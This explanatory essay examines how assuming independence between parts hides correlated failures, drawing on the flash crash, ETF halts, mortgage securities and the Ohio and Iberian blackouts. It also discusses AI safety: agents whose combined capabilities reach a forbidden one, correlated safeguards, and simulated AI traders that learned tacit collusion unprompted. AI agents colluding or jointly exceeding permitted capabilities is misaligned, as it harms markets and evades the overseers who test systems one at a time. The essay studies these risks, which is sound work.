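# When Treating Parts as Independent Hides the Interactions That Matter for Safety

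## What does it mean to treat the parts of a system as independent or separable?

People usually study a large system one part at a time. An engineer estimates how often each pump in a plant breaks, a regulator inspects one bank's books, and a drug company runs trials of one medicine. Each then draws a conclusion about the plant, the banking system or the patient. That conclusion depends on an assumption about how the parts relate to one another. If the assumption is false, the conclusion can be wrong even when every part was measured accurately. AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, uses the same method and so relies on the same assumption.

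### Independence, separability and coupling

Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their probabilities. A fair die shows a six one time in 6, so two fair dice both show sixes one time in 36.

It is easy to apply the product rule without evidence that the events are independent. At the English trial of Sally Clark for the murder of her two infants, a medical expert squared the estimated chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers, about 1 in 8,500, to get a chance of 1 in 73 million for two. The Royal Statistical Society (2002) called the calculation invalid because it holds only if such deaths arise independently within families. A court later concluded that the figure had unduly influenced the jury.

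A system is separable if an analyst can study each part alone and combine the results without error. A restaurant bill is separable because the total is the sum of the prices of the dishes. The effects of medicines taken together are often not separable. Statins, which lower cholesterol, occasionally cause a dangerous breakdown of muscle, and *Statins Neuromuscular Adverse Effects* puts the incidence about ten times higher in patients who also take fibrates, another class of drugs for blood fats. Bayer launched the statin cerivastatin in the United States in 1998. Within three to four months, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the company's internal documents showed multiple cases of interaction with the fibrate gemfibrozil.

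Coupling is the degree to which one part's behaviour depends on the state or actions of another. *Endogenous Risk*, by the economists Danielsson and Shin (2002), illustrates this by comparing roulette with poker. A bet at roulette doesn't change where the ball lands, but the outcome at poker depends on what the other players do, so a player who studies past hands as if they were spins of a wheel will misjudge the odds.

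Independence and separability don't always occur together. Two medicines from unrelated factories may have unrelated defects, but taking both can still injure a patient. Conversely, some quantities remain separable when events are strongly dependent. For example, the average number of failures in a fleet of machines is the sum of the machines' individual failure probabilities, however the failures are related.

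### Why modellers make the assumption

People treat parts as independent partly because it reduces the number of cases to check. Testing 20 on/off components one at a time takes 40 checks, while testing every combination takes 1,048,576. Assuming independence also makes the mathematics solvable. If a machine needs all of its 100 parts, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the rest, the machine works about 90.5% of the time. That calculation takes one number per part, whereas a full description of how the parts might fail together could take more than 10³⁰ numbers.

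Treating parts as independent also makes responsibility clearer, because a manufacturer can answer for its own component and a supervisor can hold one firm to one standard. Danielsson and Shin observed that financial regulation rested on viewing each institution on its own. There is also a practical reason to consider AI systems separately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a single advanced system already poses many unsolved problems, and that groups of interacting systems were still rare when it was written.

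Treating the parts of a system as independent often works. It suits what Herbert Simon called "nearly decomposable" systems, in which interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. Danielsson and Shin grant that it does little harm while markets are calm, but they object that risk management exists for periods of turmoil.

### Four ways the assumption fails

**A shared cause** is one condition that makes several parts fail together. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure. The Clark case is an example. Solicitors Journal's *Learning from the Sally Clark case* points to unknown genetic or environmental factors that may predispose a family to sudden infant death. Such factors would make both deaths more likely even if neither affected the other, so the first death is evidence that the second was less improbable than the squared figure implied.

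A **cascade** is a sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely. On a foggy motorway, one crash blocks a lane, the next driver has less room to stop, and the pile-up grows. Hammond and colleagues produced a milder cascade in text by having the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, in changing styles. After each rewrite, they asked it factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The model's writing ability stayed the same throughout, but by the eighth rewrite it was working from text that seven earlier rewrites had altered.

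**Agents that respond to one another** can produce behaviour that none of them would show alone. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, opened on 10 June 2000 and within moments swayed so hard that some walkers clung to the rails. It then stayed closed for more than 18 months. A walker pushes the deck sideways with a force of only about 25 newtons, left and then right. Danielsson and Shin presume that the engineers ignored this force because a thousand people walking independently have almost no chance of stepping in time. But walkers adjust their stance when the deck moves, which moves it further and makes everyone adjust again. In later tests, the deck's movement grew only slightly as the crowd rose to 156 people, and much faster when ten more joined.

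Danielsson and Shin concluded that the crowd was bound to fall into step, but later research has corrected them on this point. The University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained* describes a review of many swaying bridges that found little or no evidence of synchronised footsteps. People feed energy into the deck by trying to keep their balance, even when they step at random. This makes the example more useful, because a check for correlated footsteps could have found none and the bridge would still have swayed.

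**A system can have a property that none of its parts has**, even if no part is faulty. Suppose a safe opens only with two keys, and a bank gives one key to each of two clerks. The clerks can open the safe only together. Spera (2026) gives a small proof of this idea in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. One agent has capability *u₁*, another has *u₂*, and a rule says that whoever has both also gains a forbidden capability *f*. Alone, the first agent can reach only {*u₁*} and the second only {*u₂*}, but together they reach {*u₁*, *u₂*, *f*}.

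So safety, in the sense of never reaching *f*, is not compositional, which means that a system can reach *f* even when none of its parts can do so alone. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and reports a provisional patent on the paper's methods. He calls the counterexample deliberately minimal and grants that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same conclusion for AI agents that write and run programs.

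The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Buying pumps from several makers removes a shared defect but does not stop a fire from spreading from one pump to another. A shared cause, a cascade or mutual response could each produce correlated failure, in which parts fail together more often than independence predicts, so the correlation alone is not enough to identify its origin. The problem with the two keys would not show up in failure statistics, because each part does exactly what its designer intended.

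### A thousand copies

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 copies of a system, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a day. This figure is the same whether the copies fail independently or are so alike that they always fail together.

The failures are distributed differently across days. Independent copies produce about ten failures nearly every day, with a standard deviation of about three, and the chance that 100 or more fail on the same day is roughly 1 in 10⁶⁴. Identical copies produce no failures on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 failures on the remaining one.

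Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure costs the same amount to repair, the average bill is the same in both cases. If staff can cover for 50 broken copies but not for 1,000, only the identical copies are dangerous. The identical copies also look better in a short trial, because they have a 60% chance of running for 50 days without a failure, while some of the independent copies break every day.

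Real systems tend to lie between the extremes, where it matters exactly how failures depend on each other. In both of the following intermediate cases, each copy fails on 1% of days. In the first, a single fault disables every copy on 0.1% of days, and on other days each copy fails independently with a probability of about 0.9%. In the second, the copies come in ten batches of 100, and the batches fail independently of each other, but copies within a batch always fail together.

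| How the copies are related | Expected failures a day | Chance of no failures | Chance of 100 or more | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 0.004% | about 1 in 10⁶⁴ | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| One rare fault in common | 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten identical batches | 10 | 90% | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| All identical | 10 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

On an ordinary day, an analyst watching the copies that share one rare fault would see about nine failures, scattered as they would be if the copies failed independently. But if the analyst assumed independence, their estimate of the probability of a very bad day would be wrong by more than sixty orders of magnitude.

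### How many independent copies is a correlated set worth?

Statisticians summarise dependence of this kind with an effective number: how many independent units would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. Let *N* estimates each have an error with variance σ², and let *r* be the average correlation between pairs of errors. The variance of their average is

(σ² / *N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

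An average of *n* independent estimates has variance σ² / *n*. Equating the two expressions and solving for *n* gives

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0 the effective number is *N*, and with *r* = 1 it is 1, however many estimates there are. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same language model. For ten such agents, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.68 = 7.12 and the effective number is about 1.4. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.47. A hundred agents are equivalent to 1.46 independent ones.

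The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so it is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. In the table above, the copies that share one rare fault and the copies in ten batches have the same average correlation, about 0.1, and so the same effective number, about 10. Yet a day with 100 or more failures is nearly a hundred times more likely with the batches, while a day on which every copy fails is realistic only with the shared fault. To estimate the worst case, an analyst has to know what connects the copies as well as how strongly they correlate.

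### Where AI safety work relies on these assumptions

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, text or images, and may form the core of a larger system. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, usually with tools and over many steps. Franco and Gershenson describe the usual design as a loop in which the model sends a request for a computer to run a program, the computer returns the output, and the model processes that output before sending its next request.

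A single-model evaluation tests one AI model alone. Red-teaming means searching for ways a system behaves badly, for instance by trying to find requests that get past its safeguards.

Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems would soon interact. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) calls the belief behind this practice the "compositionality assumption" and argues that it fails for interacting language models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that group failures often take time to emerge and spread, so question-and-answer tests will generally miss them.

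Many decision models make a similar simplification by describing one decision-maker in an environment with fixed probabilities, which Danielsson and Shin call "a game against nature". A common form is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. If the environment includes other agents who learn and adapt, those probabilities may change.

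Repeating a test does not guarantee independent results either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined teams of answers to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two team members were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032) when measured against the average for the same question and run, but the correlation reached 0.65 for one model when errors were measured against the question's average alone. Some runs had used different versions of the prompt, and answers from the same run shared that run's deviation. Whether the answers counted as independent therefore depended on which average was used. A test can also have effects outside itself, and Lu (2026) warns in *Safe AI Evaluation* that AI systems can cause harm during evaluation, including to organisations with no part in the test.

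Developers also stack safeguards, a strategy known as defence in depth, so that harm requires all of them to fail. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the strategy in terms of "multiple layers of independent safeguards". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the product rule here too, multiplying the probabilities that each layer misses an attack to get the probability that they all do. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion attempts. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they would all fail once in ten attempts, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out.

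| Area of safety work | What the analyst assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decision models | The environment's probabilities do not depend on how other agents adapt | Agents respond to one another |
| Tests of models | Systems that are safe alone are safe together | A dangerous property exists only in the whole; errors cascade; agents respond to one another |
| Repeated test runs | Each run is a fresh draw and leaves other runs untouched | Runs share a prompt or set-up; one run changes the conditions of another |
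| Stacked safeguards | Layers fail independently, so their miss rates multiply | One weakness defeats several layers |

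## How can automated traders that each follow reasonable rules crash a market?

Traders respond to prices and trading volumes that their own trades help to produce, much as the walkers on the Millennium Bridge responded to a deck that they were moving. This feedback contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 9%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*.

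### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors who own shares often sell these contracts to protect themselves against a fall in the market. In September 2010, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint staff report on the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's account at length and adds an analysis of individual trading accounts.

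Prices were already volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program's target selling rate was 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

The first buyers of these contracts included long-term investors and high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis and simultaneously sold shares of the companies in the index, or sold SPY, a fund that tracks it. These trades spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

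High-frequency traders soon tried to sell what they had bought. With few other buyers, they began selling to each other, which the joint report compares to a game of hot potato. According to the report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

By 2:45:28, outstanding offers to buy E-minis totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to act when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price beyond a set range. Traders could still submit and cancel orders during the pause, so buyers had time to return before the next sale. When trading resumed, the price steadied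 and then rose, although the fund company's program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts and continued to sell.

Individual shares and funds fell further than the E-mini, and some kept falling after it had started to recover. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. Each sale could lower the price enough to trigger the next order, in a cascade. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had paused their systems because the price movements looked abnormal, so some sales went through at a penny a share, against placeholder offers that nobody had expected to be filled.

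Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders completed over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel all of these trades, as Moise and Flaherty (2017) recount in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. The E-mini had almost returned to its earlier level by 3:08 p.m.

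### Selling raised volume, and volume raised selling

Selling a fixed share of the market's volume is a sensible way to handle a large order, because heavy trading usually means that many people are willing to buy, so selling faster at those times should disturb the price less. This reasoning assumes that the seller's own trades don't drive the volume. On 6 May, high-frequency traders were reselling contracts they had just bought, and every resale counted as volume even when no long-term investor had agreed to hold the contract.

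Figures from Kirilenko and colleagues show roughly how much this mattered. Over the previous three days, the E-mini market had traded an average of about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, the 9% rule would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and completed the order in about two hours and twenty minutes. Instead, the program sold 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, about 2,700 a minute, and finished in roughly 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same company had sold a similar quantity using methods that also depended on price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

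A simple model shows when such a rule becomes unstable. Let *B* be the volume that other traders would have produced in any minute without the program. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in total, counting the original sale and all the resales. Then

volume this minute = *B* + 0.09*k* × (volume in the previous minute).

If nobody resells, *k* is 1 and volume settles about 10% above *B*. If *k* is 5, volume settles 82% above *B*, and if *k* is 10, it eventually reaches ten times *B*. Once *k* passes about 11, volume never settles. Each minute's trading causes more selling in the next, until the order runs out or someone halts the market. So the same rule can be harmless or cause runaway selling, depending on what other traders do with the contracts. Testing the program against recorded market data would not reveal this, because recorded volumes don't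 change in response to the program's sales.

The model leaves out prices, and volume also rose that afternoon for reasons unrelated to the program. The model shows how the loop works but does not estimate how much of the crash the loop caused.

### The dispute over causes

High-frequency traders were early suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues examined more than 15,000 accounts and identified 16 high-frequency traders by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. They compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price. The relationship was statistically the same during the crash as on the calmer days, but it changed for a larger group of slower intermediaries, whom the study calls market makers.

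This finding makes it harder to blame the crash on a malfunctioning trader, though the fast traders may still have contributed. They sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the pause, just as the price fell further, and the study makes no causal claim about the relationship it measured. A regulator who had studied these 16 accounts from 3 to 5 May would have described their behaviour on 6 May quite accurately but had no warning of the crash.

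The study also found that intermediaries would hold only a limited number of contracts. The fast traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Most of the difference was bought by a group that probably included many arbitrageurs, who could take on more because they were selling shares at the same time.

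If arbitrageurs were absorbing most of the excess, the market depended heavily on their ability to keep trading. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that the link they provided between markets failed. Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that a large seller normally reaches buyers in many markets through arbitrageurs, but when arbitrageurs withdraw, the seller can reach only local buyers. Prices of the same or equivalent securities drifted apart across trading venues seconds before the plunge, and Yueshen reports in INSEAD Knowledge that the shares whose prices drifted apart first were the first to crash.

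On this account, the fund company was partly a victim. At the widest gap, traders could buy E-minis for over 1% less than others were offering to pay for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling in the cheaper market cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. They call their evidence for the mechanism "suggestive", which seems right. Prices drifted apart before the crash, which is consistent with a broken link between the two markets, but whatever made arbitrageurs withdraw might also have driven away other buyers.

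At least one trader was also not following reasonable rules. Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, placed large orders that he intended to cancel, which is called spoofing. One of his programs typically placed five sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them within half a second whenever the price moved. This kept the orders visible to other traders but unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy supply and lowered their prices, and Sarao then bought at the lower prices.

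In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted running this program about 14 times on 6 May 2010. While it was active, its orders averaged more than 20% of all sell orders in the E-mini market. US authorities had alleged in 2015 that his conduct contributed to the crash, according to the futures industry body FIA (2015). In the agreement, Sarao admitted fraud and at least $12.9 million in unlawful gains over several years, but he did not admit causing the crash. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, his share of the blame was still under considerable debate.

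Much of what people blame for the crash was also present on days without one. Sarao ran the same program on 4 and 5 May, the fast traders followed their usual pattern all week, and the fund company had sold a similar quantity before. None of these was enough alone, and their combination in a market with few buyers better explains the crash, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### August 2015: a safeguard for one security at a time

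Regulators responded to the crash by adding automatic halts for individual securities. The version in force by 2015, called "limit up-limit down", sets a band around each security's average price over the previous five minutes. If offers to buy or sell get stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for five minutes. The designers intended the 15-second wait to handle brief shortages of buyers or sellers, and the halt to handle more fundamental changes in price. But Moise and Flaherty, economists at the SEC, found that prices returned to the earlier band after a halt, which suggests that brief shortages were also triggering halts.

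The price of one security can depend on trading in another. An exchange-traded fund, for example, owns a collection of assets, often shares, and investors buy and sell the fund itself on an exchange. If the fund becomes cheaper than its holdings, arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell the holdings until the gap closes. They can do this only if they have current prices for the holdings and can trade them.

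On Monday 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower, and many shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange did not open there on time. The exchange used a partly manual opening process on volatile days. By 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the official start, it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed, according to an SEC research note excerpted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Some funds fell far below the apparent value of their holdings, and 19% of all exchange-traded funds dropped 20% or more.

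The SEC counted 1,278 trading halts that day. *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (InvestmentNews, 2016) reports that 1,058 of them were in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while 80% of such products had no halts. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) notes that about 60% of the halts came when prices were rising from their lows. A fund that had fallen too far needed buyers to push its price back up, but a fast enough recovery could trigger another halt.

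The late openings also helped keep another safeguard, the market-wide trading halt, from taking effect. Under US rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. The official index used NYSE prices for companies listed there and Friday's closing price for any company that had not yet opened, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. The value of SPY's holdings, calculated from live prices on all venues, had fallen by 8%.

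The halts do not explain the whole disturbance. A fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 fell about as far below the value of its holdings as a comparable S&P 500 fund, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on schedule. Traders could also buy and sell NYSE-listed shares on other exchanges. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the fund halts to a surge in trading and a retreat by the firms that normally supply offers to buy and sell. The halts and late openings probably made pricing harder for firms that were already pulling back. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24 but little consensus emerging* describes a survey of fund providers, market makers and exchange officials, who agreed that the halt rules should change but disagreed on how.

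### Misjudged correlation is a different problem

Investors can also lose heavily when assets are more correlated than they assumed, even if no trader reacts to any other. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses a small example to explain what went wrong with securities built from pools of mortgages and other loans before the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose two bonds each pay $1, or nothing if the borrower defaults, and each has a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim absorbs the first dollar of losses, so its owner loses if either bond defaults. The owner of the senior claim loses only if both default.

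| How the two defaults are related | Chance that the junior claim fails | Chance that the senior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% |

The senior claim looks ten times safer than either bond if defaults are independent, and no safer if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.2 almost triples its risk compared with independence. The expected loss on the whole pool is 20 cents in every row, so an analyst who checked only the average would miss the error. Banks made the problem worse by pooling junior claims from different deals and dividing them again. If everything is independent, the senior claim on two such junior claims fails 3.6% of the time, so it looks safe even though both junior claims are risky.

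Mortgages in different cities shared a cause of default, the fall in house prices across the United States. In principle, a better estimate of the correlation would have corrected the price of the senior claims. The flash crash had no fixed correlation to estimate, because traders responded to sales as they happened. A shared cause and this kind of feedback can also occur together. Easy demand for mortgage securities encouraged lending, lending supported house prices, and rising prices made past default rates look reassuring.

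This difference affects what a supervisor should test. Historical data on defaults can help a supervisor assess a pool of mortgages, as long as the data include a bad period. For traders that respond to each other, the supervisor needs to know what each would do after the others react, which may require running them together.

### AI trading agents

The programs of 2010 followed rules people had written. Traders that learn their own strategies, or that use language models to interpret news, might react to each other in ways their owners did not plan. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulations.

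Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several traders had information about an asset's value. Each trader learned by trial and error, could not communicate with the others, and was not told to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively on their information than they would have if they had competed, which raised their profits and made prices less informative.

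This happened in two ways. In markets where prices showed fairly clearly what others were doing, the traders learned to hold back unless the price suggested that another trader had started trading aggressively, and then to retaliate by doing the same for a while. The retaliation made it unprofitable to stop holding back. In noisier markets, a trader that tried an aggressive strategy and had bad luck tended to abandon it for good. Because all the traders learned by the same method, they all became more cautious. Monitoring for retaliation would miss this second pattern, because it comes from a shared learning bias and, unlike the first, doesn't require the traders to respond to each other.

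Evidence on herding, in which traders copy others and ignore their own information, is more reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested language models in a type of experiment that economists had earlier run with people. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see earlier trades. The models relied on their own clues more than people did, and so herded less. They could still be led to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

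A model that doesn't imitate other traders can still trade the same way as most of them. Copies of one model may interpret separate pieces of news in the same way. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.68 between same-model agents, which shows how strong this agreement can be. Experiments on imitation do not test for it. Such agreement matters most when many firms use the same few models, because those firms could all decide to sell at once without watching each other.

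There is less evidence from real markets, and some of it comes from outside finance. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations had a local market to themselves, profit margins rose only if both adopted it. This would be expected if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, and petrol stations face far fewer rivals than traders in a large financial market.

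Financial authorities treat both problems as plausible risks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, listed correlated market behaviour among the main AI-related vulnerabilities in its 2024 report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It added that trading models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely, even if no person intended it. These judgements are based largely on theory and on earlier episodes such as the flash crash.

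## Why do power grids that survive any single failure still black out?

Grid engineers have never been able to study power lines one at a time, because when a line disconnects, its current shifts almost instantly onto the remaining lines, which must carry it or disconnect too. Engineers therefore test the whole network with one part missing. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with *N* components must keep working after losing any one, with all currents and voltages within limits. But the grid where North America's largest blackout began still met this rule about an hour before it collapsed.

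### What the rule tests

To apply the rule, an engineer takes a computer model of the grid at a given level of demand, removes one generator, line or transformer, and recalculates how power flows through the rest. A grid with 10,000 components requires 10,000 calculations. Testing every pair would require about 50 million, and every set of three about 167 billion, so planners test only a selection of multiple failures, such as the loss of two lines that hang from the same towers.

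The rule takes account of how the grid responds to a failure, but it treats the next failure as an unrelated event. After a loss, operators adjust the grid to withstand another, and North American rules in 2003 gave them 30 minutes to do so. That is enough time if failures are independent. If an area had 20 important lines and each failed at random about once a year, three of them would fail within 36 minutes about once in 60,000 years, but three important lines in northern Ohio failed within that time on 14 August 2003.

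An N-1 study also assumes that protection equipment works as modelled. Relays, the devices that detect faults and disconnect equipment, can have a bad setting that nobody notices until a nearby fault causes them to disconnect a healthy line as well as the faulty one. Finally, the rule depends on operators knowing which components are out of service, because they can't prepare for a second loss if they don't know about the first.

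### 14 August 2003: overloaded lines

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructed the state of the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, at 3:05 p.m. and found that it could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the one that happened next.

By then, the people responsible for the grid could no longer monitor it properly. Shortly after noon, the regional coordinator's software for estimating the state of the network had started giving unreliable results. An analyst switched off its automatic runs to fix the problem and forgot to switch them back on. At 1:31 p.m. a generating unit on Lake Erie, which had helped support local voltage, shut down. Soon after 2:14 p.m. the alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, the local utility. The control-room operators didn't notice, because a grid without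 problems would also have produced no alarms.

Three high-voltage lines then disconnected after touching trees.

| Time | Line | Load as a share of the line's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% |

None of the three lines had reached its limit, so a simulation that assumed clear space beneath them would have shown them all still working. The failures shared a cause, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall under its lines. They also formed a cascade. Each loss pushed more current through the remaining lines, which made them heat up, lengthen and sag toward the trees. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, within the half-hour that the rules allowed for adjusting the system, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know they needed to adjust it.

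Power then moved to smaller lines, and more than a dozen of them failed. At 4:05:57 p.m. another high-voltage line, Sammis–Star, disconnected without touching anything. Its relay measured the ratio of voltage to current, which drops sharply during a short circuit. Heavy current and low voltage had lowered the ratio enough to resemble a short circuit, so the relay disconnected the line, as its settings required. The failures then spread across the Great Lakes region and into New York and Ontario. By 4:13 p.m. more than 500 generating units had shut down.

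The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, according to the task force's *Interim Report* (2003). Parts of the United States had no power for two days. The investigators calculated that operators could have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed.

Keeping to the N-1 rule depended on alarms, software, tree-cutting and phone calls between control rooms, none of which an N-1 study tests. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarises the official causes of the blackout as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which helps to support voltage. One could argue from these causes that FirstEnergy broke the rule, which is a fair defence of the rule as a target.

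### 28 April 2025: rising voltage

The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds, cutting power to more than 50 million people, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises their conclusions and reports that a series of generators disconnecting while voltage rose had never before contributed to a blackout on the continental European grid.

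Reactive power explains how this could happen. It moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without delivering any energy overall, but it affects voltage. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

Many Spanish wind and solar plants exchanged reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output and did not adjust it when the voltage changed. When one that was absorbing reactive power quickly cut its output, it also absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Twice in the half-hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, but both steps reduced the load on lines, which raised the voltage.

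ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes what happened next. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking with it about 355 MW of generation, mostly solar and wind. The voltage on the main transmission network was still within its permitted range, but high voltage triggered the protection equipment on the plants' side of the transformer. An engineer who assumed that plants would stay connected throughout the permitted range would not have predicted this disconnection. About 20 seconds later, plants near Badajoz producing about 730 MW disconnected, followed within two seconds by more than 900 MW across several provinces. Each disconnected plant that had been absorbing reactive power stopped doing so, which raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

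These losses and some smaller ones before them came to just over 2,500 MW. The continental European grid keeps reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the missing power alone should have been manageable. But those reserves replace lost energy and do not hold down voltage in southern Spain. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

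The two blackouts called for different responses, because a safeguard against one kind of cascade can worsen another. In Ohio, cutting demand would have relieved overloaded lines and helped voltage recover. In Spain and Portugal, automatic systems did cut demand once generation fell short, but this also reduced the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage.

The panel blamed many interacting factors rather than any single component or technology. These included swings in power, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote a description of this combination as a "perfect storm". The evidence points more directly to how operators and plants controlled voltage than to Spain's reliance on renewable energy, which the blackout had called into question. Who should have controlled voltage better remains in dispute. Spain's grid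 operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

### A simple model of a cascade

A branching model leaves out the physics and counts failures. Suppose each failure causes *k* further failures on average. One initial failure then causes *k* failures in the next round, *k*² in the round after that, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the average total is

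1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

If *k* is above 1, some cascades die out early, but others continue until they run out of components. The average alone doesn't show how much cascades vary in size. The last two columns of the table assume that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of random events.

| *k* | Average number of failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Chance of 100 or more failures |
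|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | less than 1 in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |

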